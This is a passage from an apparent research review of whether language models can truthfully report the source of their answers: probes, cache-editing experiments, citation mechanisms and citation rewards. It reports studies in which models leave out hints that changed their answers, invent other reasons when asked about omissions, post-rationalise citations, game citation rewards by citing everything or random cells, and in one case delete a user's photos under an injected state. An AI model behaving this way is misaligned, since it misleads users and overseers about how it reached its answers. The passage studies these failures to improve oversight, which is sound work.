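The classifier predicts whether the document was in the model's training data. If it was, the model could have answered from memory, but this doesn't show that it did. A model can read "Paris" from a page it also trained on, and it can already know a fact that appears on a page it didn't train on. Yu and colleagues therefore say their method cannot certify which source produced any single answer.

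The classifier may also have learned to distinguish older passages from newer ones instead of detecting training exposure. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The models date from 2024, so their training data probably included much of the later text. Choosing unseen passages on similar topics changed the AUROC by less than 0.06 on three models, but this controls for topic, not age.

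On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because MIMIR's seen and unseen texts come from different collections. But such a difference should make the groups easier to tell apart, and the method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books that was also divided by collection.

On a benchmark from July 2026, Trinh and colleagues found that ContextCite and three other attribution methods performed near chance. None of the four methods outputs a source label, so the researchers derived labels from the scores. For two of the methods, they labeled a segment as contextual if it received more than an equal share of the total score, and otherwise as already covered by the model's weights. But a segment can also score low because it is irrelevant, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

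One of the four methods, TokenShapley, computes its scores from hidden states. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of the other three but barely changed TokenShapley's. It was still the best at separating the sources, but hardly better than chance. Access to the hidden states is therefore not enough if the method computes the wrong quantity from them.

The benchmark can't measure how well a method detects the source a model used, because even a perfect detector could score 50% on it. If the model takes all six segments from the prompt and none from memory, the correct label for all six is "contextual", but the benchmark labels three of them as coming from the weights because they were in the fine-tuning data. Trinh and colleagues discuss AttriWiki but did not run its probe, so their results don't directly contradict the probe's scores.

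### Why the scores are so far apart

The high and low scores come from different tasks, and none of the tests grades a probe on the case that matters most.

| Test | Sources the model had | What the label records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki | One | Which source was available | Macro-F1 up to 0.96 |
| SQuAD and WebQuestions | One | Which source was available | 92% to 99.6% right |
| ParaRel | Both, in conflict | Which value the answer matched | Macro-F1 0.77 to 0.81 |
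| SQuAD with known facts | Both, in agreement | No label | 87.1% classified as contextual |
| Yu and colleagues | Document, perhaps memory too | Whether training probably included the document | AUROC 0.71 to 0.95, but chance on MIMIR |
| Trinh and colleagues | Document, with memory of half the segments | Whether fine-tuning included the segment | About 50% right |

When only one source is available, researchers who know which one it is also know which one the model used. A deployed system often has both. Qwen2.5-7B could produce about half its values without the retrieved passages, so for those claims, knowing which sources were available would not show which one the model used.

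AttriWiki's result for known facts covers this situation and at first looks encouraging, since the probe classified 87.1% of those answers as contextual. In the substitution experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage for 86.8% of the values it already knew.

But the two rates can match even if the probe mislabels individual answers. If a probe labeled 87.1% of answers contextual at random, and 86.8% were contextual, it would be right 77% of the time (0.871 × 0.868 + 0.129 × 0.132). Only 13% of the answers it labeled parametric would have come from memory. The two studies also used different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

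### Four tests before a signal is used in training

A developer who wants to train a model's source reports on a provenance signal needs to know that the signal is accurate for individual answers. The experiments so far suggest four ways to test this.

The signal should outperform any text-only baseline, meaning anything that can be computed from the prompt and the answer, including a plain search for the answer in the prompt. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studies probes that predict whether an answer is correct. When models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the hidden-state probes on new data. Labelling correctness with rough rules also created a false signal that survived transfer tests, so success on a new question set doesn't prove that a probe works.

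The baseline should also include the model's own output scores, which can contain much of the information a probe finds. In a controlled logic task, a 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, while a probe on its hidden states separated right from wrong conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over these scores shrank to 0.008.

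A probe on another model's hidden states would be a further useful baseline. On the same logic questions, a probe on Phi-3.5 reached 0.990, because whether a conclusion follows is a property of the text that any capable model can compute. Provenance, by contrast, depends on what one particular model did. If a second model only reads the prompt and the finished answer, and a probe on its hidden states predicts the source just as well, the original probe is probably detecting something in the text.

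The test set should include many questions where the model knows the answer and the passage agrees, and developers should report the score on these questions separately. An average over all questions can hide poor performance on them, as it did for the output-probability signals.

**Comparison with intervention labels.** Developers can test whether the probe detects the source when the answer doesn't reveal it. They would take the probe's reading from the original run, where memory and passage agree, and compare it with the label from a second run with an edited passage. Abbas and colleagues did not run this comparison, but it is feasible, since both they and Brink and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It would need more questions, because so few of the known values came from memory, and a probe that works on numbers and dates, most of which AttriWiki leaves out. The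 labels themselves are uncertain, because editing the passage can change which source the model uses.

The result should include precision as well as ranking. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of claims from each source, and 8.2% of claims come from memory, the rate Abbas and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 63% of the claims it labels parametric would actually come from memory. If its accuracy fell to 72.4%, the weighted probe's accuracy with misleading passages, precision would be 19%.

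A probe can detect a signal that accompanies the use of a document but plays no part in it. To test whether the signal is causal, researchers can shift the hidden states along the probe's direction w while the model answers a question on which its sources conflict. In the France case, shifting toward "parametric" should change the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and shifts of the same size in random directions should not.

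This kind of control is possible, at least with directions chosen for the purpose. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) derives a direction from the difference between prompts with no context and prompts with conflicting context. Pushing along it raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5% on one dataset, and from 36.0% to 54.4% on another. However, a direction derived from irrelevant context, which could not have supplied the answer, raised the share on the first dataset to 74.0%, which is 82% of the full effect. Much of the effect may therefore be a general response to the presence of context. Afendulev and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the directions they found in cached states, which may reflect what evidence was available instead of what the model used.

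*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations tested for truthfulness and sentiment. Developers therefore have to test the probe's own direction rather than rely on success with another. If steering along it doesn't change the answer, the probe may still be accurate on the current model, but it may be detecting only a by-product of reading the document. Training could then alter that by-product while the model kept using the same source.

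## How models produce statements about their sources

Even with an accurate provenance signal, training can make a model's source reports accurate only if the model still has a record of the source when it reports. A user asks for the source after the model has answered, and if no record remains by then, the model can only guess, for example by saying that any famous fact came from its own knowledge. Researchers can look for such a record by changing parts of the model's internal state between the answer and the report and checking whether the report changes.

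### Three explanations of a source report

Afendulev and colleagues did this in October 2026. They compared three explanations of how a model that has answered "Paris" arrives at its report:

- It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
- It judges whether the answer fits what it already knows.
- It reads a trace that its earlier computation left behind.

Such a trace would be in the key-value cache. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key k and a value v, and saves them. When it processes a later token, it computes a query vector q and combines the saved values:

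output = Σ a_j v_j, with a_j proportional to exp(q·k_j / √d),

where d is the number of entries in each key. The keys determine how much the later token draws on each earlier one, and the values determine what it takes from them.

A token's cached vectors depend on the tokens before it as well as on the token itself. The vectors for "What is the capital of France?" therefore differ depending on whether the question follows a document about France or one about snow. This means researchers can change the cached vectors while keeping the words of a conversation the same.

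Afendulev and colleagues used 155 facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors. Each fact came with several one-sentence documents of equal length. In the prompt, they told the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's knowledge, and to answer from its own knowledge if no document was relevant. They then asked for the source of the answer, and the model reported either "context" or "knowledge".

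| Document | Answer | Report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

They tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen3. They kept only the runs that gave the answer and report in the table, so that any later change would be due to their edits. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except when OLMo-3-7B was given documents about a different subject. In that case 81% to 82% qualified, and the rest failed mainly because the model refused to answer.

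### Editing the document and the cache

After a model had read "Tokyo" in the document and answered "Tokyo", Afendulev and colleagues deleted the document's cache entries, or replaced them with entries for the sentence about Canada, and asked for the source. All four models still reported "context" in every case. They also gave a model that had answered "Paris" from memory a document that stated the answer, and it still reported "knowledge" every time. The models could quote the new document when asked, so they had access to it. Rereading the document therefore can't fully explain these reports.

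Next, the researchers left the document alone and replaced the cached vectors for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every eligible report switched to match the run that the vectors came from. When both runs had the same kind of document, no report changed.

These results are not fully independent. Moving the question-and-answer cache from a run with the document about Canada into a run with the supporting document produces the same cache as inserting the supporting document into the Canada run. The 0% and the 100% are therefore partly the same result. However, the transplants also included other pairs of documents, and they worked on longer texts. With Wikipedia paragraphs adapted from the DynamicQA benchmark, between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

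The model's report depends on the document it had when it answered, even though "Paris" fits its knowledge equally well in every run. So the model also can't be judging the answer only by what it knows.

Much of the trace exists before the model writes the answer. When both runs answered "Paris", replacing only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of reports on three of the models, while replacing only the answer's cache changed 0% to 3%. On OLMo-3.1-32B, the results depended on the direction of the transplant, and in one direction replacing only the answer's cache changed 59% of reports. The answer also mattered more when it was false. After Qwen3-32B answered "Tokyo", replacing the question's cache with one from a run about a different subject changed only 14% of its reports.

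### Finding the part of the cache that matters

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for a simple pattern within the cached values. At each layer, they averaged the values over the question and over the answer, and computed the difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

d = mean(V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

V′ = V ± αd.

Adding d to the cached values should move the report toward "context", and subtracting it should move it toward "knowledge". α sets the strength, where 1 is the average difference between the two kinds of run. In the two smaller models, d was computed from some kinds of fact and tested on others.

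At α = 3, this changed 98.9% to 100% of reports for all four types of document, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1%. At α = 1, the method changed at most 43% of reports, and none in four of the eight combinations of model and document. It therefore needed larger changes than normally occur.

A further test didn't need this amplification. For a direction u of length 1, the component of a vector v along u is (v·u)u. The researchers transplanted the donor's vectors v_D but restored this component from the recipient's original vectors v_R:

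v = v_D − (v_D·u)u + (v_R·u)u.

They did the same for the keys, adjusting them to keep each key's length constant. They also tried the opposite, copying only the donor's components.

| Edit to the question-and-answer cache | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full transplant | 100% | 100% |
| Transplant, but restore the recipient's components along u | 1.1% | 0% |
| Transplant, but restore other components of similar total size | 100% | 94.7% |
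| Copy only the donor's components along u | 97.9% | 100% |

The components along u made up 12% to 16% of the squared difference between the two runs' values, and 25% to 36% of the difference between their keys. So a fairly small part of the cache accounted for nearly all the change in the reports.

### A record of use, or of what was available

The trace might record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. The table of documents and answers is consistent with both possibilities, because the model reports "context" exactly when the document answers the question.

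The researchers had no separate label of the true source when the document said "Paris". When it said "Tokyo", the answer must have come from the document, but a relevant document was also available.

The difference matters because a report based only on which sources were available could look accurate. In the substitution experiment, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passage even when it had memorized the value. Always reporting "the document" in those cases would have been right 87% of the time but wrong for every answer that came from memory.

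Afendulev and colleagues found some evidence that the direction is connected to which source the model uses. They applied the same direction while the model answered questions where the document contradicted its memory. When the instructions favoured the document, steering toward memory switched 71% of answers on OLMo-3-7B and 51% on Qwen3-8B. When the instructions favoured memory, steering toward the document switched 85% on OLMo and 73% on Qwen. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except on OLMo when steering toward the document, where they switched 24%.

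But this doesn't settle the question, because the direction came from comparing relevant and irrelevant documents. Steering may make the document seem irrelevant, and the model would then answer from memory and report "knowledge".

Afendulev and colleagues also compared runs that had the same false document but instructions favouring either the document or memory. For 48% of facts on OLMo-3-7B and 78% on Qwen3-8B, the model switched sources as instructed, correctly reported which one it had used, and passed similar checks with an irrelevant document. This shows that reports can follow the source used even when the available document stays the same. However, the model's answers changed along with the instructions, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so the reports could have depended on either. The researchers conclude that they have not isolated a record of which source the model used.

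Their results also cover only short factual questions, selected runs and one wording of the source question. They don't show how often source reports are accurate in ordinary use.

### How a model decides to write a citation

A model writes inline citations while answering, so it may produce them differently from source reports. In June 2026, van Dort and Heuss studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. They instructed the model to cite the document only for information taken from it. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same structure about something else.

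They used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. After each replacement, they measured the model's preference L for starting a citation, which is its score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop. They then calculated

score = (L_patched − L_distractor) / (L_relevant − L_distractor).

If they patch the run with the irrelevant document, a score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

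The decision to cite starts with a match between names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and information about it reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but replacing the activation at that word could restore or break the citation. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Corrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

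Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's state at the answer token was not among the strongest influences on citation, although signals converge there in the later layers. That state should be especially important if the model cited a document because it had taken its answer from it. They suggest that citation may instead depend on a process that matches names and runs alongside answering. This would fit the earlier finding by Wallat and colleagues that planted words can attract a citation.

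They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components that favour citing by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the missing citations. Reducing a set of necessary components to 0.6 of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. Amplifying the components that favour citing also helped on HotpotQA, where questions need several documents, but it raised the rate of fully correct citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

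The comparison may exaggerate the role of name matching. The two documents had different subjects, so patching was bound to find components that detect the subject. Using a document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would test whether a matching name is enough. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that answering and citing use separate components. They studied only one model.

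### Why reports and citations can differ

The two studies are compatible because a citation and a source report are different acts. When the model writes a citation, it chooses between a bracket and other tokens at one point in its answer. A source report is the answer to a new question, and the model can draw on everything cached from the earlier question and answer to produce it. The model could have a usable record of its source and still cite by matching names. Neither study checked whether the citation and the report agree for the same answer.

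In both studies, changing the model's state at the question can change the report or the citation. That state depends on the preceding document, even when the question's words stay the same. The state at the answer matters less in most cases. One explanation that fits both studies is that the model marks a question as one the document addresses, then uses this mark for both reports and citations. If so, reports and citations would show that a relevant document was present, but not that the model used it.

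Training source reports could also leave inline citations unchanged. Developers who want both to be accurate would have to test both.

### Influence and mention

Models also explain their answers in other ways, which researchers have tested more widely. These tests compare whether a factor changed the model's decision (influence) with whether the model's explanation names that factor (mention).

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They then looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). When reinforcement learning led models to rely on hints more, the models mentioned the hints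 less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

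The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the scoring method. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method based mainly on keywords counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledged. A stricter language model judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted only 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

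Users often see only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the reasoning does. By a keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A follow-up on the same models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. But nobody had asked these models to explain themselves in the final answer, so leaving out the hint is different from misreporting a source when asked.

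Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, requested lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. Such insertions reduced the share of lists with the expected item by 56 to 93 percentage points. Afterwards they asked the model about the omission, for example, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

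When the inserted reason was mild, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name, the three models gave it as their reason 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of the time. When it was an outburst of hatred for humans, the rates were 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9%. The models often gave unrelated reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

Hao and colleagues report follow-up answers for all 30,000 samples with an inserted reason, apparently including those where the list still contained the expected item. If so, the rates for DeepSeek-R1 are too low, because it kept the item in 26% to 44% of its lists. The effect on the Qwen3 models would be small, since they kept it in at most 14%.

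At least one reply described the inserted sentence and its place in the hidden reasoning, so the model could sometimes access the record, but a record alone doesn't ensure an accurate report. The models gave acceptable reasons much more readily than offensive ones. Training that rewards citing documents could similarly make a model less likely to report that it answered from memory.

### Reporting on internal states

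An explanation can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets stricter conditions for introspection. A model's report must be accurate and depend causally on the internal state. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must represent being in that state before reporting it. The source reports in the cache experiment meet the causal condition, and the fixed wording rules out inference from the output, but their accuracy remains unknown.

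Lindsey tested introspection by injecting a known state. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he subtracted a model's average activations for other words from its activations for "Tell me about bread". He then added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect an injected thought.

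Another of his experiments bears more directly on provenance. He forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word, the model more often claimed the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect. The model's report apparently depended on its earlier activations, so altering them could make the report false.

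A simpler form of this task can be solved by looking back at the text. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell words they had generated from words they had read. They identified every generated word because those words were still in the prompt. Overall accuracy varied by model and format. Llama 3.3 70B was right at least 94% of the time, while Gemma 3 12B fell to about chance when trials were part of a chain. When a document contains "Paris", looking back at it doesn't show whether the model got "Paris" from there or from another source.

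Open-weight models rarely report injected states by default. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the cache of an earlier turn and removed the injection before asking about it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. When they converted the states at intermediate layers into word predictions, the signal for "yes" was strong near layer 60 of 64 and fell sharply in the last few layers. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so no single prompt reliably brings out the ability.

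*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) tested eight open-weight models. None could detect changes to its computation better than chance, although the necessary information was present in its activations.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) applied the same framework in November to a direction associated with pain, which strongly affected behaviour. When choosing between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under a direction for sadness. Yet the model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials of the main experiment, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model began its report.

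### Separate steps for noticing and naming

This silence may be partly because models decide whether to report a change separately from what to report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked three models to identify the position or answer "none". For the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, the models identified the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the positions.

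Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group affected whether the model reported any position, and the other affected which one. Resetting the first group to its normal state made the model answer "none" more often, even when the second group still carried the location information. A model could therefore have information about its source and still give a default report.

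Training affects this default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The post-trained version made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%.

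In the same work, training OLMo-3.1-32B on pairs of better and worse responses gave a detection rate 14 percentage points above the rate of false claims. After supervised fine-tuning on only the better responses, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the rate of false claims. Supervised fine-tuning might still work for source reports, because these responses came from general training data and weren't labelled examples of introspection.

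Ferrara tested supervised training more directly by training a small set of additional weights to report the injected state. The text of the training conversations was identical in every condition, so the models could learn the right label only from their internal states. On 40 new tasks, the trained models named the state correctly every time, while the untrained models never named an injected emotion. But when Ferrara trained models on some states and tested them on others, they correctly reported only 0% to 6% of the new ones.

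### What training has to work with

A model can learn to report a state it doesn't report by default, as long as information about that state reaches the point where it reports. For source reports, the cached question and answer contain information that affects the report. The direction that Afendulev and colleagues found also worked for kinds of fact they hadn't used to compute it, which gives some reason to expect training to transfer further than it did between Ferrara's injected states. But they tested only short factual questions and changed the reports directly instead of training the model.

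There is still no evidence on whether the cache distinguishes the two sources when both contain the answer. Developers could test this the same way they would check a probe, by comparing the original caches with intervention labels, using only facts that the model knows equally well.

A probe that works on hidden states wouldn't fully answer this question, because the model has access only to the cached keys and values when it later gives its report. It computes these from the hidden states entering each layer, so the last layer's output isn't cached. A probe on the last layer, like the simplest one that Brink and colleagues tested, could use information that isn't available for the report.

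If the caches differ, training could teach the model to base its reports on that difference. If they don't, training only how the model reports could at best teach it to guess from clues such as how famous a fact is. To do more than guess, the model would have to keep a record of its source while it answers, which would require changing how it processes the document and question.

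## What different rewards teach a model about citing

Developers already train models with rewards that affect, or might be expected to affect, how the models cite. Depending on the reward, a model must answer correctly, cite a passage that supports the answer, cite text whose removal would change the answer, or write a response that people or other models prefer. A model can earn most of these rewards without citing the source it used.

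### Rewards for correct answers

A search agent is a model that writes search queries, reads the results and then answers. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that match a reference answer. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful.

They used the planting test, which Wallat and colleagues had devised:

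1. The model answers a question from five passages. In Khan and Bhuyan's version, every sentence of the answer ends with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of those sentences and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered one.

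In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

Wallat and colleagues ran their version on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. They counted only the cases in which the new answer repeated the old statement, which were 63% to 70% of the total. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant one that the model had not cited, and 55% when it was one that the model had cited for something else.

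Such rates don't show how often the model would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the second term is always zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The model always picks its most probable next token, so it then repeats its original answer. For passages borrowed from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the second term. The model cited these passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

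The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages because the model cited them, so 100% had a citation without planting. After planting, 79% to 90% still had a citation somewhere in the new answer, which would have looked like severe post-rationalisation without the control. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

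The main comparison used retrieved passages that the model had not cited. All three search agents started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so any difference from that model must come from later training.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
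| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent showed a detectable improvement on any question set. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the base model, with a rate 3.0 points higher (interval 1.2 to 4.8).

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. An improvement that large would halve the rate on NQ and would be impossible on RAGTruth, so the intervals are more informative. They rule out an improvement of more than 0.7 points for any agent on RAGTruth, but Search-R1 could have improved by as much as 6.9 points on NQ. A modest benefit is therefore still possible on the three question sets drawn from Wikipedia.

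Khan and Bhuyan attribute the result to the reward, which does not depend on which passage an agent cites. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search, but not for its citations.

Unlike in training, the agents could not search and had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. They answered "I don't know" to 15% to 52% of questions, depending on the model and question set, and the test excluded these. The study also had no model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of fine-tuning in general.

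A moved citation can also be interpreted in more than one way. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage contained the words of the answer, so the model may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check cases by hand.

The test also misses careful post-rationalisation. Suppose a model answers "Paris" from memory and then looks for a passage that states the capital of France. Planting "Paris" in a passage about snow would not change its citation, so the model would pass. The rates in the table therefore measure how easily matching words lead a model to cite a passage, and the share of answers that came from memory could be higher or lower than those rates.

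Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the test to training by penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute and need no judge. But a model could still answer from memory and avoid the penalty by matching passages to its answer by meaning instead of wording.

### Rewards for support

A reward can instead require the cited text to support the answer. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to add a tag after each sentence of its answer. The tag lists the supporting source sentences and labels the use of each as quotation, compression (summary) or inference. They call these tags provenance, but their training labels record which source sentences support the answer rather than which ones the model used.

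The labels came from existing questions with documents and reference answers. GPT-4o proposed source sentences for each sentence of an answer, and experts checked that the sources fully supported the sentence and that the described relation between them was right. The experts saw only the texts, and Qwen3-8B had not written the answers, so the labels could not record how Qwen3-8B would produce its own answers.

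Supervised fine-tuning on 12,540 examples came first, followed by reinforcement learning on 5,256 more. The reward was

R = α·R_sim + β·R_prov.

R_sim measures how closely the wording of each generated sentence matches the most similar reference sentence. R_prov compares the tags using F1.

| Model | F1 of the tags | Similarity to the reference answer (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 32.5 | 35.6 |
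| Supervised fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then R_prov only | 60.3 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then R_sim only | 24.7 | 11.9 |

The supervised stage accounts for nearly all the improvement in the tags. Reinforcement learning with both rewards added less than one point, although it raised the overall score given by a model judge from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5.

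Surprisingly, training on similarity alone (the last row) made the answers less similar to the references. This may be because R_sim averages over the sentences the model writes, so a single well-matched sentence can earn the full reward even if the rest of the answer is missing. The model may therefore have learned to leave content out. R_prov averages over the reference sentences, so it penalises omissions.

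Post-rationalisation can earn the full GenProve reward, because the reward R depends only on the generated text and the reference text. If a change to the weights made the model answer "Paris" from memory instead of from the document, but didn't change the answer or its tag, the reward would stay the same. The label "quotation" would still count as correct, since it requires only that the two sentences have similar wording. The reward does discourage some bad citations, such as citing the document about Berlin's nightlife for the capital of Germany. It therefore teaches a model to find the right supporting sentence, which a skilled post-rationaliser also does.

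Rewards that use a model as judge have the same gap. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge takes a statement and the cited snippet and rates how well the snippet supports it. The same kind of check performed at chance against the intervention labels.

These rewards can be flawed even as measures of support. A model can raise its chance of citing the right document by citing all of them, so *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines a reward for covering every step of the reasoning with a penalty for irrelevant citations. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells. When the researchers removed the reward term they call faithfulness, the models' score on that term fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.972 to 0.031 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The models still wrote concise, well-formed citations to real cells, but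 they chose the cells essentially at random.

Overall quality scores may not reveal citation problems. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained an agent to write research reports and switched off its citation reward partway through training. The agent's average score over four benchmarks was 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it.

Models can also learn to cite documents from their training data, without any passages in the prompt. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen et al., 2025) taught this with a method called Active Indexing, which continues pretraining on synthetic questions and answers that link titles to facts and facts to titles. On Qwen2.5 models, this raised citation precision by up to 30.2 points over appending the title to each document. A citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim or was the expected one. The method therefore teaches which document goes with a fact. Thousands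 of training documents may state that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that has learned to name one of them has not recorded which ones it learned the fact from. For the fictional documents in the paper's benchmark, the cited document is more likely to be the actual source, because the model could not have learned those facts elsewhere.

### Rewards from removing context

*SelfCite* comes closer to rewarding use, because its reward depends on how the model responds when cited text is removed. It adds the necessity and sufficiency scores described earlier, which measure how much less likely the answer becomes without the cited sentences E, and how likely it stays when they are all that remains of the context C. The term log p(answer | C) appears in both scores with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

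reward = log p(answer | E) − log p(answer | C without E).

The reward is high if the cited sentences make the answer likely on their own and the rest of the context does not. The table shows worked examples with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| What the model cites | p with C | p without E | p with only E | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fact unknown to the model, stated in one passage* | | | | | | |
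| That passage | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| An irrelevant passage | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| *Fact unknown to the model, stated in two passages* | | | | | | |
| One of them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| *Fact known to the model, stated in one passage* | | | | | | |
| That passage | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
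| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the model doesn't know the fact and only one passage states it, the reward works well. When two passages state it, removing one changes nothing, so citing the one the model read earns no more than citing the other. Citing both earns the full reward, even if the model read only one.

Memory has a similar effect, since the model can still give the answer after the passage is removed. All the rewards in the last two rows are close to zero, but training uses their order. Citing the passage still scores higher than citing nothing, so the reward favours citing the document even if the answer came from memory.

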